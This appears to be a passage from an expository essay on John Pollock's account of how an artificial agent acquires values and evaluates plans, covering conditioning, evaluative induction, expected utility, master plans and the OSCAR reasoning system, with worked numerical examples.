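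Pollock allowed that an agent could have some very simple concepts built in, which would give conditioning more to start from than bodily states. For example, a field mouse has an innate fear of a hawk's shadow, which requires it to recognise a shape but not to know what a hawk is. The agent could also have more complex built-in concepts of itself and of agents like it, because its own structure stays the same wherever it goes. Pollock suggested that these concepts may explain people's natural responses to property and revenge.

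An agent with a built-in concept of unfair treatment would be much closer to valuing democracy. But conceding that an agent could have such a concept weakens the case against built-in values, since many of the things people care about most concern other people. Pollock left open whether such crude mechanisms could account for the more complex social side of human liking.

### Learning from experience

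Conditioning changes what an agent responds to, but the agent also has to find out what it responds to and record this in its database. Pollock called this evaluative induction in his 2006 book. It is ordinary causal learning applied to the agent's own liking. The agent notices how its situation-liking changes in situations of a certain kind, works out how much of the change those situations caused, and stores how much change it can expect from them.

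Suppose a woman eats Greek food on five evenings, and it changes her liking by 5, 6, 4, −5 and 5. The average is 3. She then remembers that she had a cold on the bad evening. She can now store a value of 5 for Greek food in her database, with an exception of −5 for Greek food with a cold. But perhaps she went with the same friend on all the good evenings. If she enjoys his company just as much over a bad pizza, most of the increase in her liking came from him, and she should lower her value for the food.

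In his review of Pollock's book, Morton found this kind of induction plausible. He was sure it would work better in some environments than in others, and asked whether normal human environments suit it. They suit it well for restaurants, because people can try many and know the result the same evening. But most people choose a career or have children only a few times, the effects take years to appear, and much else changes in the meantime. Someone facing such a decision has little experience of her own to learn from and has to rely largely on what other people tell her.

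### When people know better

A feature-liking that comes from conditioning doesn't always change when a person learns that the liking is mistaken. Suppose a man wins a lot of money on his first visit to a casino and is miserable on each of the next thirty. He knows this and can work out that another visit would make him miserable too, but the casino still appeals to him, so he goes. Pollock blamed practical irrationality on such likings in an early abstract of *Irrationality and Cognition*.

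A mistaken association doesn't always make a person irrational in this way. Suppose a woman catches a stomach virus on the night she eats oysters and feels averse to them afterwards, even though she knows they didn't make her ill. If eating one would now disgust her, she is right to expect not to enjoy it and can reasonably order something else. Her conditioning has changed her situation-liking as well as her feature-liking, whereas the gambler's feature-liking conflicts with how he feels at the casino.

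People probably have such likings because working out the expected value of every visit or meal would take too long, while a liking lets them decide at once. The abstract of the 2008 version of *Irrationality and Cognition* gives a broader explanation, that people have difficulty overriding "built-in shortcut modules" that make thinking more efficient. Conditioned likings would then come from one such shortcut. Pollock traced irrational beliefs to the same source, because people can partly direct their own thinking. The gambler, for instance, may avoid adding up his losses.

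The broader explanation also fits Pollock's own trouble with skiing better, since he mentioned no dislike that he had to overcome. If people's desires usually come from a quick process that makes little use of what they know, then his knowledge that he enjoyed skiing needed to override that process but did not.

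## How an artificial agent would form goals and judge plans

In *Cognitive Carpentry*, Pollock's model of how an agent turns its values into action has seven kinds of mental state. Hitchcock lists them as beliefs, the two kinds of liking, intentions (plans the agent has adopted), and three kinds of desire. A primitive desire sets a goal, an instrumental desire gets the agent to fill in a plan it has adopted only in outline, and a present-action desire gets it to do something now.

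Suppose a hiker is thirsty, which gives her a primitive desire to drink. She decides to refill her bottle at a stream on her map but doesn't know how to reach it, so she forms an instrumental desire to find a path. At the stream, she has a present-action desire to kneel and fill the bottle. Pollock thought an agent needs present-action desires because plans often don't specify when to take each step. The hiker may have planned to fill her bottle and cool her feet without deciding which to do first.

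### Two routes to a goal

An agent can arrive at a goal by reasoning. If it believes it would like its situation more with some feature than without it, it has a reason to make that feature a goal. Such reasoning takes time and a lot of experience, and a thirsty animal may have little of either. Pollock therefore also gave the agent "optative dispositions", which are tendencies to want certain things, such as food when it is hungry or an end to pain. Some are built in, and conditioning can add others. They are Q&I modules that propose goals, which the agent adopts unless it finds something wrong with them by reasoning.

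Suppose a patient wakes up thirsty after an operation and knows that drinking now would make her sick for hours. A built-in tendency makes her want to drink, but she can work out that she would like the result much less than staying thirsty. In a fully rational agent, this conclusion would remove the desire, but the patient will probably go on wanting the water.

Pollock also used this model to argue against Hume's view of reason. Hitchcock explains that the model includes three steps that can be criticized as irrational even though they don't end in a belief. The agent moves from beliefs about what it would like to a desire, from beliefs about the value of plans to an intention, and from its strongest desire for a present action to that action. An agent with only true beliefs could therefore still be irrational, for example if it knew which plan was best but adopted another.

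### Acting on the strongest desire

In the 1995 model, the agent does whatever it most wants to do at that moment. This works only if the strength of each desire matches the value of acting on it. When a desire comes from a plan, Pollock bases its strength on the part of the plan that the agent hasn't carried out yet. Suppose a man has spent three days building a shed and could finish it in an hour. He can't get the three days back, so the strength of his desire to continue should depend only on the remaining hour and the value of a finished shed.

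Desires that come from built-in tendencies are harder to fit into this rule. Hitchcock gives the example of people who must ration food or water to survive. They may have a fierce desire to consume what is in front of them and only a weak desire to wait, and they may die if they act on the stronger desire.

Pollock seems to have assumed that reasoning would dispel the fierce desire in a fully rational agent. Hitchcock replies that it would also be rational to keep the desire and override it. Hitchcock seems to be right, and an engineer might prefer his version. Thirst keeps an agent looking for water, and if reasoning could switch it off, the agent would lose a useful warning whenever the reasoning was mistaken. But if the agent can override even its strongest desire, then its desires only suggest options, and it chooses among them by their expected value.

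### From a feeling to the value of a plan

To calculate expected value, the agent must turn situation-liking, which changes from moment to moment, into a single number for a whole plan. Pollock did this by treating situation-liking as the rate at which the agent's life produces value, much as speed is the rate at which a car covers distance. Suppose half an hour at the dentist lowers your liking by 6 points per hour, a total loss of 3 points. Without the filling, toothache would lower it by 2 points per hour for the next ten hours, a total loss of 20. Although you dislike the whole visit, going leaves you 17 points better off.

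Pollock called one complete way that things might go after an action a scenario. If *L*(*t*) is how much the agent likes its situation at time *t*, the value of a scenario *S* is the total liking it contains:

*V*(*S*) = ∫ *L*(*t*) d*t*, from *t*₀ to *t*₁

Here *t*₀ is the time of the action and *t*₁ is the time when the agent stops functioning. Pollock extended every scenario to the end of the agent's life because he could find no natural place to stop sooner. He also saw no reason to give future liking less weight than present liking, since the probabilities of the scenarios already account for the chance that the agent won't live to enjoy it. *L* has to be the liking the agent would have if it were well informed, so that the experience machine doesn't score well.

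The agent doesn't know which scenario will follow, so it weights the value of each by its probability. With a finite number of scenarios, the expected value of an action *A* is:

*EV*(*A*) = *P*(*S*₁ | *A*) × *V*(*S*₁) + *P*(*S*₂ | *A*) × *V*(*S*₂) + …

### Making the calculation possible

No agent could use these formulas directly, because there are infinitely many scenarios, each of which has infinitely many details and lasts for the rest of the agent's life. Pollock solved this by comparing each change of plan with the "null change", in which the agent keeps its existing plans and which he gave a value of 0. Most of what makes your life pleasant or unpleasant will be the same whether or not you make a sandwich, so you can leave it out of the comparison.

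You can also evaluate a scenario without imagining all of it. You pick out the few features you expect to change how much you like your situation, look up their values in your evaluative database, and assume, unless you have reason to think otherwise, that nothing else will make a difference.

The sandwich is Pollock's own example, though he didn't put numbers to it. Suppose you are hungry. Going to the kitchen costs you 0.5 and making the sandwich costs 1.5, for a total cost of 2. Eating it is worth 8, of which 5 is the pleasure of the food and 3 is relief from hunger. There is a 10 per cent chance that the cheese has gone off, in which case you will throw the sandwich away. The expected value of the plan is:

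0.9 × 8 − 2 = 5.2

You multiply only the 8 by 0.9 because you do the work whether or not you get to eat the sandwich. The result is above 0, so making the sandwich is better than carrying on as you were, though another plan might be better still.

People usually leave this to a Q&I module. In Pollock's view, they imagine the outcomes, get a feel for how likely and how pleasant each one is, and "mush them all together" into an estimate. The accuracy of the estimate is limited by how well they imagine the outcomes, which is why the foreign traveller's estimate failed. According to Hitchcock, Pollock thought that an artificial agent might be able to do the calculation explicitly.

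### Why the agent judges plans together

A plan's value also depends on what else the agent intends to do. In another of Pollock's examples, an agent has planned to visit a friend this afternoon, and then an important errand comes up. It could do both, but the visit would be too rushed to enjoy. Suppose the visit alone is worth 5, the errand alone 8, and both together 7.

The agent already plans the visit, so making no change leaves it with 5. Adding the errand raises this to 7, a gain of 2. Replacing the visit with the errand raises it to 8, a gain of 3. The agent should therefore drop the visit, even though the visit is worthwhile on its own and there is time for both. An agent that considered only whether to add the errand would have missed the better option.

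Pollock concluded that the agent should evaluate "intention changes", which can add and withdraw several plans at once. This is correct, but it makes the search much larger. An agent with 20 plans has more than a million ways of choosing which to keep, before it considers new ones. In the 2006 book, Pollock dealt with this problem the same way he dealt with the database. The agent presumes that the combined value of its plans is the sum of their individual values, then looks for plans that interfere with one another and repairs them.

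### Allowing for what the agent can't do

The expected value of an action depends on what will happen if the agent performs it, but the agent may be unable to perform it. In *Rational Choice and Action Omnipotence*, Pollock (2002) gave the example of someone who would rather go to a film than stay at home with a book, but can get there only by bus, and there is a 50 per cent chance of a bus strike. The risk of a strike should affect the decision, but it doesn't affect the expected value of going to the film, which covers only the cases where the person gets there.

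One answer is to evaluate trying to go. That accounts for failed attempts, including their downsides, but sometimes an agent can't even try. Suppose someone shows you a wooden block, burns it in an incinerator, and then asks you to paint it red. Nothing you could do would count as trying. If the burning was a trick and the block is safe, you still can't try as long as you believe it is gone.

Multiplying the expected value of trying an action by the probability of being able to try it can give the wrong answer. Suppose you will get $10 whatever you do. Action *A* would certainly bring you another $10 if you tried it, but there is only a 50 per cent chance that you will be able to. Action *B* is certain to be possible and brings you another $1. *A* is the better choice, since it gives you an even chance of an extra $10. But if you multiply the totals, *A* scores 0.5 × 20 = 10 and *B* scores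 1 × 11 = 11.

The mistake is to discount the $10 that you will get anyway. Pollock therefore discounted only what the action adds, and called the result expected utility:

*EU*(*A*) = *P*(can try *A*) × [*EV*(try *A*) − *EV*(nil | can try *A*)]

"Nil" means doing none of the actions under consideration. *A* and *B* now correctly score 0.5 × (20 − 10) = 5 and 1 × (11 − 10) = 1, respectively.

The formula compares trying *A* with doing nothing *when you can try A*, because being able to try may be evidence that something good has already happened. Suppose you have no money and a one-in-a-million chance of winning a $20 note in a lottery. You can try to turn that note round in your hand only if you have won, so the expected value of trying is $20. But you would have the $20 whether or not you turned the note, so the formula correctly gives trying to turn it an expected utility of 0.

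Pollock showed that ranking actions by expected utility is equivalent to ranking policies of the form "try to do *A* if you can". If you can't try, such a policy has you do none of the alternatives, which makes little sense if one of them is worth doing. Suppose seeing a film is worth 8 to you, reading a book 5 and doing nothing 0. You can try to see the film only if the buses are running, which has a probability of 0.5, and you will find out at six o'clock whether they are. The film then has an expected utility of 0.5 × 8 = 4, so the book seems better. But if you plan to see the film if the buses are running and read the book otherwise, your expected utility is 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 5 = 6.5. Neither action has that value by itself, so you have to evaluate the plan to find the best choice.

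### Improving a master plan

In Pollock's 2006 account, an agent chooses among plans and performs an action because it belongs to a plan the agent has adopted. But he argued in *Against Optimality* that the agent shouldn't simply pick the plan with the highest expected utility, because plans differ in scope and interact with plans the agent already has. His example of such an agent was a rover exploring a largely unknown planet. Suppose a plan to photograph a crater is worth 3, and a plan to photograph the crater and then drill into a rock is worth 7. The rover could photograph the crater and then do something better than drilling, so the higher value alone doesn't justify choosing the longer plan. And if the rover can always add another worthwhile step, there may be no best plan.

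Pollock's alternative was "locally global planning". The agent combines everything it intends to do into a master plan and judges a new plan by how much it would improve the whole. In *MANUAL Chapter 2*, part of his guide to OSCAR, Pollock explained that an agent can't wait to see every alternative, since there are infinitely many. It should adopt the best plan it has found so far and replace it if it finds a better one.

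The master plan will always have gaps, partly because the agent doesn't have all the information yet. Pollock gave the example of agreeing to pick up a friend whose flight arrives "sometime Thursday afternoon". You can't plan when to leave home until you know the arrival time more precisely, but you can still promise to be there. A driver crossing an unfamiliar city can choose the roads in advance but has to see the traffic before choosing a lane.

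But an agent that improves its plans a little at a time can get stuck. Suppose a woman lives next to her office in a town she doesn't much like. If she only moves house, she will have a long commute, and the same is true if she only changes jobs. Doing both would make her much happier, but she can't get there by single steps that are each an improvement. Pollock's intention changes allow her to do both at once, provided she thinks of it. Decisions this large are worth a much wider search than usual, and the agent needs some way of recognising them.

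### What the builder has to supply

The designer has to let the agent read the number that measures how much it likes its present situation, but it would be unwise to let the agent set that number, for the reason discussed with the physicist's pill. Pollock made a similar point about beliefs. If an agent could believe whatever it wanted, it could believe that it had achieved its goals and do nothing to achieve them.

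The agent must also learn what causes what, and how probable various outcomes are. Pollock thought that a sufficiently sophisticated agent could do this, and that the only question was whether it could learn fast enough. A child soon learns that putting a finger in a candle flame hurts, but in a hostile environment it would not survive long enough to learn much else without adults to protect it. Pollock expected artificial agents to need protection and teaching in their "intellectual infancy" too. He was concerned with the agent's own survival, but the people around it might also need protection while it learns what its actions do.

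### What OSCAR could do by 2008

By 2008 OSCAR was an impressive reasoner but still far from being this agent. Its basic architecture had been running since the early 1990s, except for the part that would let it think about and redirect its own thinking. On 212 logic problems, it was on average 40 times faster than Otter, a leading theorem-proving program. But Pollock called the architecture only "the skeleton of an agent". OSCAR had no sensors and no means of acting on the world, and he hoped to work with roboticists to add them.

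In one demonstration, OSCAR had to plan how to find out the time while it was in a library. It worked backwards from the goal and produced a two-step plan to go to a clock and read it. Pollock admitted that this planner was "not particularly impressive", though it showed that a program could plan by defeasible reasoning. The demonstration involved no values or probabilities, because Pollock supplied the goal and each action was certain to work. He was still building a planner that would weigh both.

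This matters because Pollock argued in *Cognitive Carpentry* that a theory of rationality can be correct only if it can be implemented, and that the only conclusive way to show this is to build a system that implements it (the passage appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Artificial Intelligence*). OSCAR went some way towards meeting this standard for his theory of defeasible reasoning, but not for his theory of values, because the program had no likings of its own to learn from.

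### Could an agent work differently?

In 2001 Pollock wrote that it was "hard to see how" an agent could cope with unrestricted surroundings unless its values came from situation-liking. He went further in the paper's conclusion, saying that such an agent must work this way. But in 1995 he had allowed that feature-likings could be fundamental in some rational agents. According to Hitchcock, Pollock thought such an agent would need amounts for its basic feature-likings and a way to compute its liking for combinations. The evaluative database provides both.

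Pollock argued against this design in 2001 on the grounds that an agent can't start with values for things it has no concept of. But it could start with a few simple values and extend them. Suppose a robot is built to value a full battery and disvalue damage to its body. Once it learns what thunderstorms are and that they often damage it, it can give them a negative value. If it later finds a shelter that makes storms harmless, it can correct that value. To do this, the robot needs to learn what causes what, but it doesn't need an overall feeling about its situation.

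Such a robot would value storms and shelters only for their effects on its battery and body. Its designer could get it to value new things for their own sake by adding a form of conditioning that gives value to whatever regularly accompanies something it already values. But conditioning can give value to the wrong things, as it did for the gambler who still felt drawn to the casino. Pollock's agent can correct this mistake by noticing that it feels miserable there. The robot could check the value it gives the casino only against its other stored values. If it trusted only the built-in ones, it would never value anything new for its own sake, and if it trusted the conditioned ones too, it might be using one mistake to check another.

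This is an advantage of situation-liking, since it gives the agent a standard separate from its stored values. The separation isn't complete, because conditioning can change situation-liking too, as it did for the woman who could no longer enjoy oysters. A designer might also accept, or even prefer, an agent that never values anything new for its own sake. Pollock therefore had a good reason to build his agent around situation-liking, but he didn't show that every agent in an open environment must work that way.
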